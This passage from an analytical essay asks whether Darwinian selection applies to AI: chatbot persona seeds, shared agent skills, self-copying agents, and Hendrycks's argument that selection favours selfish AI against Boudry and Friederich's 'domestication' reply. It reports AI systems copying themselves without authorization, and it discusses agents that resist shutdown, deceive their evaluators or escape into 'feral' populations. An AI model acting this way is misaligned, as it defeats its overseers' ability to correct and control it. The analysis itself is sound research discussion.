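| Shared disaster | 18 | 57 | 9 | 23 |
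| Shared resource | 56 | 91 | 19 | 15 |

Group size matters partly because of chance. If half of all users are collective, on average one in 16 random groups of four will consist entirely of collective users, who then do very well together. A random group of 64 will practically never be all collective. In a small group, a user's success therefore depends partly on which other users happen to be in it, and this lowers S.

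*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a bias towards cooperation persisted among 12 agents that played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. The study used a Moran process instead of imitation, so either the smaller population or the different rule could explain the contrast.

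### Personas that recur across users

Outside the laboratory, nobody assigns parents. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) looked through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts and recorded 115 cases in which a user, typically of GPT-4o, announced that the chatbot had "awakened" as a character with its own name. The user and chatbot then posted joint manifestos about spirals, recursion and AI consciousness, often decorated with alchemical symbols. Lopez found almost no cases from before January 2025, a sudden rise at the start of April and a decline in August, the month OpenAI briefly withdrew GPT-4o.

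Some users also shared texts for recreating these personas. A "seed" is a short prompt meant to bring out a similar character in someone else's chatbot. A "spore" is a fuller record meant to restore a particular character, sometimes on another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half the time they produced a persona of the right general kind.

These observations come from a hand-collected sample of people who post in public. Lopez's estimate of 2,000 to tens of thousands of cases in total is a guess. Calling the personas "parasitic" is an interpretation. Lopez uses the word for personas that harm their users, and thinks most do, mainly by reinforcing false beliefs. One reader objected that Lopez had shown no data for "most". Lopez also suspects that some personas act deliberately to spread themselves, which is even harder to establish from posts.

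Douglas (2026), in *Persona Parasitology*, argues that the pattern of text is what reproduces, and that the persona is more like a symptom. This fits Godfrey-Smith's framework better than treating the persona as the reproducer, because a seed text can have offspring whether or not the character it produces has any aims. A persona's friendliness is therefore a poor guide to why its text spreads. A seed that produces a sincere and gentle character may spread because people want to help it.

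### Recurrence without descent

Similar personas could appear in many conversations because the model tends to produce them, with no text passing between users. No persona would then be the parent of another, just as no frost pattern is the parent of similar patterns on other windows, so Lewontin's heredity condition would fail however alike the personas were.

Much of Lopez's evidence supports this. A fashion that spreads from person to person normally starts small, but these cases multiplied suddenly across many users. Lopez mainly suspects an update to GPT-4o on 27 March. Some users were upset to find their insights in other people's posts and assumed someone had stolen them, which suggests that these users had not knowingly copied anyone. A reader added that Claude Sonnet 4 drifted into similar mystical conversations, although its training data probably ended before GPT-4o's spirals became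 common.

Real copying can also make unrelated texts alike. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* describes chains of models in which each model rewrites the previous one's text, so small biases may add up and pull the text towards certain forms. Suppose each rewriting keeps 80 per cent of the difference between a text and the form the model tends towards. After ten rewritings, only about 11 per cent of the original difference remains, so two texts with different ancestors could end up nearly identical.

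There is also evidence for descent. People copy seeds, and a persona that reappears on another company's model with the same name and history almost certainly got them from its spore. But Lopez gives no success rate for similar conversations without a seed, so the figure of about half is hard to interpret. If a persona appeared in 50 of 100 seeded conversations and 30 of 100 unseeded ones, the seeds would account for only 20 of the 50.

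A better test would also include an equally mystical prompt with different names and phrases. As with Herb and Alice's child, we need to know whether a different parent would have produced different offspring. Spirals are weak evidence of descent if the model produces them anyway. An invented name or an odd spelling mistake that keeps reappearing would be much stronger evidence.

Recurrence and descent may both produce these personas. Suppose 100 users meet such a persona without a seed, and each case leads on average to half a new case through shared texts. The first 100 cases lead to 50 more, then 25, and so on, for a total of 200. Half of all cases would have a parent, yet the personas would soon die out if the model stopped producing them spontaneously. Most lines of descent would also be too short for selection to improve the personas much.

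The later decline is consistent with both this mixture and recurrence alone. In the comments on *Persona Parasitology*, one person revisited the cases they had originally tracked and reported that only about half were still active by December 2025. Another commenter thought that new cases had largely stopped with the end of GPT-4o.

Douglas predicted that if selection was strong, distinct strains should have appeared by late 2026, such as seeds that specialise in spreading more seeds. Features that help a text spread should persist, while arbitrary ones such as spirals should be more likely to drift. If the personas all still looked the same, that would count against strong selection. But Douglas noted that differentiation could take longer if few people were affected, since there would be fewer rounds of copying.

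One commenter objected that personas cannot evolve by natural selection because computers copy a model's weights without errors. That is a good argument about instances, but it doesn't apply to the texts, which people and models alter constantly. A more serious difficulty is that a model can deliberately write a more persuasive seed, so variation may be directed. Douglas replied that human culture also mixes planning with selection, and that selection still accounts for much of cultural change.

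How much of a persona survives copying depends on what we measure. Some users' chatbots wrote messages entirely in emojis and other symbols, which anyone can copy perfectly. When Lopez asked several models to translate one of these messages, most found a vague theme of connection and freedom, Kimi K2 found a warning about protecting human imagination, and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to assign it a meaning. The fidelity of heredity (H) was therefore perfect for the symbols but low for their meaning.

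### Skills copied between projects

An agent skill is a folder of instructions, and often small programs, that tells an AI agent how to do a particular job. Developers share skills by copying them between repositories, the folders that hold software projects on the website GitHub. GitHub keeps dated edit histories, which make the descent of skills easier to trace. Seddik (2026), in *Skill Constellations*, used these histories to reconstruct 2.19 million occasions on which a repository acquired a skill. One web design skill reached 972 repositories over 12 generations of copying.

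Seddik's method dates skill folders reliably but is less reliable at identifying their sources. For 1,534 folders, the software that installed the skill had recorded its true source. The method dated 94.6 per cent of these folders to within a week but identified the right source for only 26.7 per cent. It usually attributed the skill to a large catalogue that already held it, so the network shows the main channels of distribution better than exact parentage.

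Similarity alone is an even weaker guide. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, compared 137,470 skills and found that 66.8 per cent closely resembled at least one other. Some of those pairs might have arisen independently, for example because two developers asked the same model for the same kind of skill. In one case, though, someone had taken a skill for finding security flaws and moved all 26 blocks of code out of the main file, but left in the original author's name, an arbitrary detail that points to copying rather than coincidence.

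A copied file is identical to its source, and most copies then stay unchanged. Only 20.9 per cent of copies in Seddik's data incorporated a later edit to their source. An improvement in one repository therefore seldom reaches existing copies, which keeps the lines of descent more separate than automatic updates would.

How widely a skill spreads depends heavily on the repository that hosts it. Developers usually copy whole collections, so a mediocre skill can spread because it sits beside good ones. When developers choose a source for a bundle, they are about three times as likely to pick a repository that has been copied twice as often as another, other things being equal. GitHub stars, a public measure of popularity, barely predict which repositories will be copied.

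The number of further copies is also extremely uneven. Seddik describes it with a standard formula, the negative binomial distribution, in which the chance that an adopted skill leads to no further copies is:

P₀ = (1 + m/k)^(−k)

The average number of further copies per adoption is m, and a smaller k means those copies are spread more unevenly. Seddik estimated k at 0.086. If m were 1, about 80 per cent of adoptions would lead to no further copies, compared with 37 per cent if copies occurred independently at the same average rate. Because so few members leave nearly all the offspring, one catalogue's choices can outweigh a small difference in quality.

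A skill can also work less well after it moves to a new host. When skills are copied between the folders of different agents, a third of the copies now go from one brand of agent to another, and many of these still refer to tools that only Claude Code provides. These skills are only partly exchangeable in Matthewson's sense.

Skills compete only loosely for attention. On ClawHub, a public registry for the agent program OpenClaw, the top 10 per cent of skills received 47 per cent of downloads, according to *After the Party* (2026). Downloads of models on Hugging Face are far more concentrated. An agent can also install many skills at once, so choosing one need not exclude another.

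### Character files on a social network

Many OpenClaw agents post on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Each agent's character comes largely from SOUL.md, a text file its owner can edit. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) traces much of what agents post to such identity files and to the rest of their context.

*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) reports that more than a third of messages in Moltbook's first three and a half days were exact duplicates of a few viral templates. Attention was scarce, with 93.5 per cent of comments receiving no reply. Exact duplicates are good evidence of a common source, but they are not enough to establish who copied whom, or whether agents, people or simple programs posted them.

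Agents can also change in response to their audience. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they posted more after receiving many upvotes and drifted away from their stated characters. Such a change is heritable only if it enters a text that another agent later receives. This could happen if an agent edits its own SOUL.md, which some have permission to do (*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, 2026), and someone then copies the edited file.

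### Scores for inherited text

These scores are inferences, except where an experiment's rules fix them.

| Parameter | Prompts in the simulated market | Shared skills | Persona seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | Intermediate | High for files | High for pasted text, probably low for the resulting persona |
| V | Intermediate | High | Intermediate |
| C | Intermediate | Not measured | Not measured |
| S | High | Low to intermediate | Low |
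| α | Intermediate | Intermediate | Probably low |

C is the least certain. The market prompts improved steadily on average, but fitness landscapes for prompts can be rugged.

S is high in the market because every prompt runs on the same model with the same questions. It is low for seeds because the same words may work on GPT-4o and fail on a later model, or appeal to one reader and bore another.

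Competition in the market is intermediate because an agent goes bankrupt through its own losses, whatever its rivals earn, and agents compete only to fill the places that bankruptcies leave. In the donor game α is high, since exactly six of the 12 agents survive each generation. Persona seeds may compete for the attention of a single user, but most potential users have never seen one, so a seed that gains a convert seldom takes one from another seed.

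## Self-copying agents and the prediction of selfishness

A persona seed spreads only when a person or a chatbot passes it on, and an open-weight model has offspring only when a developer builds on it. An agent that could copy itself would not depend on anyone's choice. A population of such agents would start new copies of themselves on any computer they could reach and compete for processing time. This population is hypothetical, but much of the alarm about AI and natural selection concerns it or something close to it.

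Part of the necessary ability already exists. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cite evaluations from 2025 and 2026 in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and exploited security flaws to make unauthorized copies. Müller and colleagues accept that evolution did not produce this ability. It is probably a by-product of training models for general computing work.

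### Why copying is not enough

An agent that copies itself exactly gives selection almost no variation to act on, as with the thousand instances of one model, because every descendant is the same program. Some copies may last longer because they land on computers that nobody checks, but their success depends on location, as it did for the valley possums.

Copies could inherit differences if each agent passed on its notes, or if agents redesigned their successors. Redesign produces directed variation, which can arrive much faster than useful copying errors. *Evolvable AI* (2026), an earlier paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, uses the term for AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. A statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where one of the three works, adds that such systems could inherit acquired traits and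 improve by design.

Self-copying agents could also borrow code. In Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, the biologist Rob Brooks compares this to gene transfer between bacteria. A language model might work out what it needs to survive, then find code that does it. The general idea is older than language models. Lo and Zhao credit a 1991 essay by Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin with the prediction that artificial organisms might one day take control of their own evolution, which would then run far faster than biological evolution.

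Redesign is also risky for the agent's lineage. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's search, only about half of the new agents could still edit code. At that rate, an agent has to make about two redesigned successors to leave one that can still edit code. Outside a laboratory, nobody would keep an archive of earlier versions for it. An agent could reduce the risk by also making exact copies of itself.

The following scores are guesses about populations that nobody has studied.

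| Parameter | Agents that copy themselves exactly | Agents that redesign their successors |
|---|---|---|
| H | High | High for whatever the redesign leaves alone |
| V | Practically none | High |
| C | No effect | Probably low for single changes |
| S | Low | Intermediate, and higher if agents face similar computers |
| α | High once computing power is scarce | High once computing power is scarce |

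While spare computers are plentiful, the agents would resemble Lewontin's bacteria in unlimited broth. That phase could be short, because a line that started with one agent and doubled every week would pass a million agents after twenty weeks.

### From selection to selfishness

Hendrycks expects selection to have bad results well before agents escape human control. He argues that competition between companies and between countries may weaken safety measures until natural selection becomes a dominant force in AI development, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, meaning that they pursue their own interests with little regard for humans.

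This outcome can arise even if nobody wants it. Hendrycks imagines one company that tells its agent to pursue a goal without breaking the law, and a less responsible company that tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The second agent has all the first agent's options plus some illegal ones, so it will do at least as well unless someone penalizes it for using them.

A small advantage is enough for one type of agent to dominate if there are many generations. Suppose one task in fifty offers a chance to earn 50 per cent more by breaking a rule, and that in each round companies run copies of each type of agent in proportion to its earnings. Agents that take these chances earn 1 per cent more on average. If they start with half of the market, they have more than 99 per cent after 500 rounds. That takes five centuries if a round lasts a year, but about three weeks if it lasts an hour. Hendrycks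 makes the same point about time, since he thinks AI generations could pass in minutes.

He also expects people to give up control gradually. If a company's agent has written good advertisements for a year, checking each one starts to look like a waste of money. The company may then give the agent a vaguer goal, a bank account and authority over other agents. An agent that resists being switched off has an advantage at this stage, particularly if something like a power grid has come to depend on it. Once AI systems design their successors, human intentions matter less with each generation.

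Natural selection sometimes favours cooperation, for example between relatives or between partners who can return favours. Hendrycks doubts that these conditions will hold between people and much more capable AIs. He also thinks it would not be enough for some developers to build altruistic agents, because others would build less altruistic ones that outcompete them.

### Breeding for docility

Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks changes the meaning of "natural selection" between his premises. He uses Lewontin's conditions to show that AI development counts as natural selection, but dog breeding meets those conditions too. His evidence that selection produces selfishness comes mostly from wild organisms, whose reproduction nobody supervises.

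Breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient. A dog that attacks people may be killed or kept from breeding, so aggression lowers its fitness. Boudry and Friederich use human control of reproduction as their test of domestication. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, because most of them choose their own mates. Current AI systems meet it more clearly, since people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw.

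The example of the rule-breaking agent can show when a breeder would succeed. Let g be the extra earnings from a breach, as a fraction of normal earnings, and let q be the probability that overseers catch the breach and delete the agent. An agent that obeys the rule leaves one successor on average. An agent that breaks it leaves (1 − q)(1 + g), so breaking the rule brings no advantage once:

q ≥ g / (1 + g)

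Overseers need to catch only a third of breaches if a breach yields 50 per cent more than normal work, but 90 per cent if it yields ten times as much. How often opportunities for a breach arise doesn't affect these thresholds. As Boudry and Friederich say, the outcome depends on the breeder.

A company that profits from a breach has less reason to look for it. Boudry and Friederich respond to worries about the market by pointing to aviation and nuclear power, which became safer despite commercial competition. Airlines lose customers when they seem careless. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing led to expensive settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy.

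These examples are reassuring only where the buyer shares the danger or the law makes the seller pay for any harm. A passenger who chooses a careless airline risks their own life, but a firm that hires a ruthless negotiating agent may profit while others are harmed.

Boudry and Friederich also acknowledge that AI has far more uses than a reactor, and so more ways to fail, and that engineers understand much less about how it works. They reply that breeders managed for centuries without knowing about DNA, although some new potato varieties turned out to be poisonous. Poor understanding makes breeding less reliable, but breeders can still direct it.

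They also warn against equating "domesticated" with "safe". An army could breed AI systems for lethality while keeping full control of their reproduction, much as people have bred dogs for fighting. So their reply, if it succeeds, removes one reason to expect selfish AI but leaves open what people will choose to breed.

### Hiding from the breeder

Unlike a puppy, an intelligent agent may understand what its breeders want and, if it is already somewhat selfish, may pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich consider this objection and answer that it comes close to assuming what Hendrycks needs to prove, because the deceptive agent is selfish from the start. They add that a truly Darwinian version of the objection would need selfishness to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it.

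The charge of circularity is only partly fair. The argument from instrumental convergence may be wrong, but it does not assume an instinct for survival. According to this argument, self-preservation and power are useful for almost any goal. An agent might deceive its developers for the sake of some other goal, since it can achieve little once it is switched off. Boudry and Friederich leave this argument outside the scope of their paper. Boudry later wrote in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* that it rests on contested assumptions about how intelligence and motivation are connected.

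Deception could also spread without any hidden motive if it raises an agent's score. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) gives a model in which this happens even though people control reproduction throughout.

### A tree of programs

Mutations in DNA are mostly small and roughly reversible. An AI that designs its successor might change nearly everything at once, and its descendants are unlikely ever to return to the original design. Harris therefore replaces the fitness landscape with an endlessly branching tree. Each point on the tree is a program, and its branches lead only to the successors it might design, never back to an earlier program.

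People decide how much computing power to give each program's descendants, and this is the program's fitness, f. They do not control which successors it designs. If y is the amount of each program in the population, then:

yₙ(t + 1) = Σ Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ(t)

Here Qₙₘ is the probability that program m designs program n as its successor. In the sum, the amount of n in the next generation depends on how many parents could have produced it, how well they did, and how likely they were to design it.

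Fitness does not have to rise in this model. If every program designs exactly one successor, which is slightly worse than itself, selection has no alternatives to act on and the programs keep getting worse forever. A program's long-term prospects depend on what Harris calls its lineage exponent, the average growth factor of its whole line over many generations. For example, a program with a fitness of 3 whose descendants all have a fitness of 1 soon falls behind a program with a fitness of 2 whose descendants also have a fitness of 2. A child's lineage exponent can be lower than its parent's but never higher, because the parent's line includes the child's.

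To guarantee improvement, Harris then requires every program to have at least some fixed probability, η, of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and produces only copies of itself. If the fitness that programs can reach also has an upper limit, average fitness approaches the highest reachable value, and almost the whole population ends up close to it.

Suppose a program with a fitness of 3 makes locked copies a tenth of the time, and all its other descendants have a fitness of 2. In the next generation, 10 per cent of the population is locked. The locked copies triple each generation while the others double, so they are in the majority after six more generations and make up 99.7 per cent after twenty.

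Ordinary copies would not be enough to preserve the original design. If they redesigned their successors nine times out of ten, the number of exact copies would be multiplied by only 0.3 each generation. The design would vanish for the same reason that a good sequence is lost beyond Eigen's error threshold. Locking prevents this by letting some of the population preserve the best design so far while the rest explores new ones.

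Without the upper limit on fitness, a new program may have so many offspring that they far outnumber all the earlier locked copies, even if most of those offspring are failures. Programs with very low fitness can then keep reappearing in large numbers.

### When deception pays

In the part of the model that bears most directly on domestication, people judge the programs, and a program's fitness is the sum of its real capability and its skill at deceiving the judges:

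f = f_C + f_D

With locking and a limit on fitness, the population approaches the highest reachable values of both capability and deception. Suppose capability can add up to 10 to a program's fitness and deception up to 4. The best honest program then has a fitness of 10, and the best deceiver has 14. If the two types start in equal numbers, deceivers outnumber honest programs by about 29 to 1 after ten generations.

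The result depends heavily on Harris's assumptions. In the model, capability and deception are independent, so learning to deceive never makes a program worse at its work. The judges also never learn. If they became suspicious and started to penalize deception, f_D could turn negative and selection would favour honesty. Boudry and Friederich had asked why developers would not respond in this way, and the model cannot be used to answer that question because it includes no developers who respond.

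A breeder who wants docile programs but can only reward the appearance of docility will select for that appearance, whether or not the programs are selfish. This weakens Boudry and Friederich's suggestion that deception presupposes selfishness. The flattering version of GPT-4o is a mild example, since users' ratings helped to produce behaviour that OpenAI did not want. OpenAI noticed and reversed the change within days, which supports Boudry and Friederich's point about developers' responses, although successful deception would be harder to notice than flattery.

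Harris proposes basing reproduction on objective tests, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgement. Programs might still find ways to cheat on the tests, but selection would no longer specifically reward misleading people. But many qualities people want in an AI, such as tact or honesty about uncertainty, are hard to test without a human judge.

### Going feral

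Boudry and Friederich call AI systems that copy themselves without human supervision "feral", like domesticated animals that escape and breed on their own. They agree with Hendrycks that if such systems also varied and competed for computing time and money over many generations, the systems would probably come to seek dominance and resist being switched off.

Attempts to remove self-copying agents could make matters worse. In the Quillette article, Boudry points out that the copies that best evade destruction are the ones that reproduce, as with pests and resistant bacteria. After centuries of effort, people have eradicated only one infectious human disease, smallpox.

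Yet Boudry and Friederich think domestication could end without evolution becoming blind. They suggest that intelligent agents might plan their own development, and they doubt that a superintelligent system would submit to a process as clumsy as natural selection. They see no reason to expect such self-modification to be any blinder than human breeding.

Planning by self-designing agents does not seem enough to protect their population from blind selection. A dog breeder can stop any dog in the kennel from having puppies, but a self-designing agent controls only its own successors. It can make them peaceful, but it cannot stop a rival from making more aggressive ones, and if the aggressive ones seize more computers, they will become more common. Each agent would direct the variation within its own line, but no one would direct selection between lines, just as no one directs the spread of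 a genetically engineered plant that escapes from a field. Planning would protect the population only if one agent, or a group that kept its agreements, controlled everyone's reproduction.

Boudry and his critics now disagree mainly about how near this danger is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry call evolution under human control a breeder scenario and evolution in an open environment an ecosystem scenario. Boudry accepts the distinction but thinks they overstate how close the ecosystem scenario is.

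Müller and colleagues reply that even breeding can go wrong, because people can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare disasters. An agent that passes 10,000 tests without a failure could still have a true failure rate of about 3 in 10,000, which would mean about 300 failures in a million uses. Harris's model doesn't rule out such disasters either, because a population made up almost entirely of good programs can still contain one that causes a catastrophe.

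Their other main argument is precautionary. They think people should act on the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society. They also cite the fact that Hendrycks shares their intuition, which is much weaker evidence than their point about testing. One can accept Boudry's claim that the danger is not close and still support strict rules now, because keeping AI reproduction under control may be easier than regaining control later.

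Such rules need a way to distinguish a breeder scenario from an ecosystem. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that the distinction will be hard to use in regulation without measurable thresholds. They propose assessing the whole system around a model as well as the model itself. That fits the evidence on agents with memory, since a model with fixed weights may still be part of a system whose notes or prompts evolve as a population.

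### Marginal populations that cause harm

A population of escaped agents might still fall well short of a paradigm case. The agents might make large changes when they redesign themselves, borrow freely from one another, and survive mainly by luck. Cancer is a reason to think that natural selection could still have a substantial effect on such a population.

The cells of a healthy body are a marginal Darwinian population, but cancer brings them closer to a paradigm one. A cancer cell competes with its neighbours, which raises α, and its success depends more on its own mutations and less on its place in the body, which raises S. Thirty doublings turn one cell into a billion. Most cancers die with their host, so selection has at most a lifetime to improve them. That is too little time to produce anything as complex as an eye, but the cancers can still be fatal.

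A cancer can do so much harm with so little evolution because it starts with a working cell. The cell's ancestors evolved the machinery for growth and division over billions of years, and a few mutations are enough to remove the restraints on it. An AI agent would also start with abilities its population did not have to evolve, because engineers have already given it skill at planning, persuasion and programming. Selection would only need to make the less restrained variants more common, and that can happen even in a minimal population like the bacteria in broth.

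A marginal score gives some reassurance that AI will not evolve complex new drives, because that would take many cumulative steps. It gives much less reassurance if a harmful variant already exists. A distribution explanation, which accounts only for how common each variant is, could then explain all the resulting harm.

Marginal populations can also become less marginal. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes cancers that spread from one animal to another, including a venereal tumour in dogs, a facial tumour in Tasmanian devils and several cancers in shellfish. Each began in the body cells of one animal, outlived that animal, and became a separate line that accumulates mutations and evolves as a Darwinian population in its own right.

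Rainey's cases suggest that whether copies escape matters more than how many there are. A body contains trillions of cells whose lineages all end when it dies, while a single transmissible tumour can outlive its first host by thousands of years. Like the body's cells, the instances of an AI model are harmless in evolutionary terms as long as every new one has to come from the developer's file.

Sterelny, in the symposium by Dennett and colleagues, objects to relying on scores for a different reason. The ants that guard bullhorn acacias benefit from this work only because it helps their home. He sees two ways to describe the case in Godfrey-Smith's framework and finds problems with both. If the population consists of ants alone, the description includes their behaviour but omits its effect on the trees, which is why the behaviour evolved. If it consists of pairs of ants and trees, the description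 includes that effect, but the population is very odd and would get a marginal score, even though selection has powerfully shaped the partnership.

He also gives the example of a parasitic barnacle that makes its host crab develop like a female, and the crab then cares for the barnacle's eggs. Here too, the important adaptation is an effect on another organism.

Godfrey-Smith's co-evolutionary answer treats the ants and the trees as separate populations. It works well for this case because we then don't have to score the partnership itself. The answer needs only a small change for the barnacle, because most of the adaptation may be on one side.

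For AI, this means a low score for one population can be misleading if a different population is evolving. Someone who studied chatbot-user pairs might find no clear parents or offspring and conclude that selection was weak. Meanwhile, the texts that pass between users could be evolving to hold their attention. People would change very little in that time, since a human generation lasts decades, so the relationship could be more like that of the barnacle and the crab than that of the ants and the acacias.

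### Humans and AI as one inherited unit

A partnership can also become so close that the pair reproduces as one, as our cells do with their mitochondria. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, proposed that people and AI could also come to reproduce as a unit. If every child received an AI system derived from those its parents used, families would pass on both genes and AI, and selection could act on the combination.

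His later paper describes two other possibilities. In one, large AI systems do not reproduce but change the conditions under which people reproduce. He thinks current language models broadly fit this description. In the other, AI lineages that reproduce independently become tied to human partners, as bacteria did to the cells that took them in.

Rainey thinks that partnerships with independent AI lineages could become new Darwinian populations, as inherited combinations could. Inheritance within families would need a strict rule, because if each child received the newest model from a large company, nothing in the AI would come from the parents, and H for that part of the combination would be close to zero. Evolution would also be slow, since ten human generations take about 250 years and the inherited technology might be obsolete within two years.

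Rainey also gives the example of a business, where the process could happen faster. Firms compete, but they do not normally have offspring that resemble them. If a firm's AI held its routines and its training and decision-making methods, someone could copy the AI into a new company and hire new staff around it. Competition would then favour the combinations of AI and staff that were best at producing similar companies, and people might keep their jobs only if they complied with the AI's routines. Rainey warns that humans could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate, and that having created AI would not protect them.
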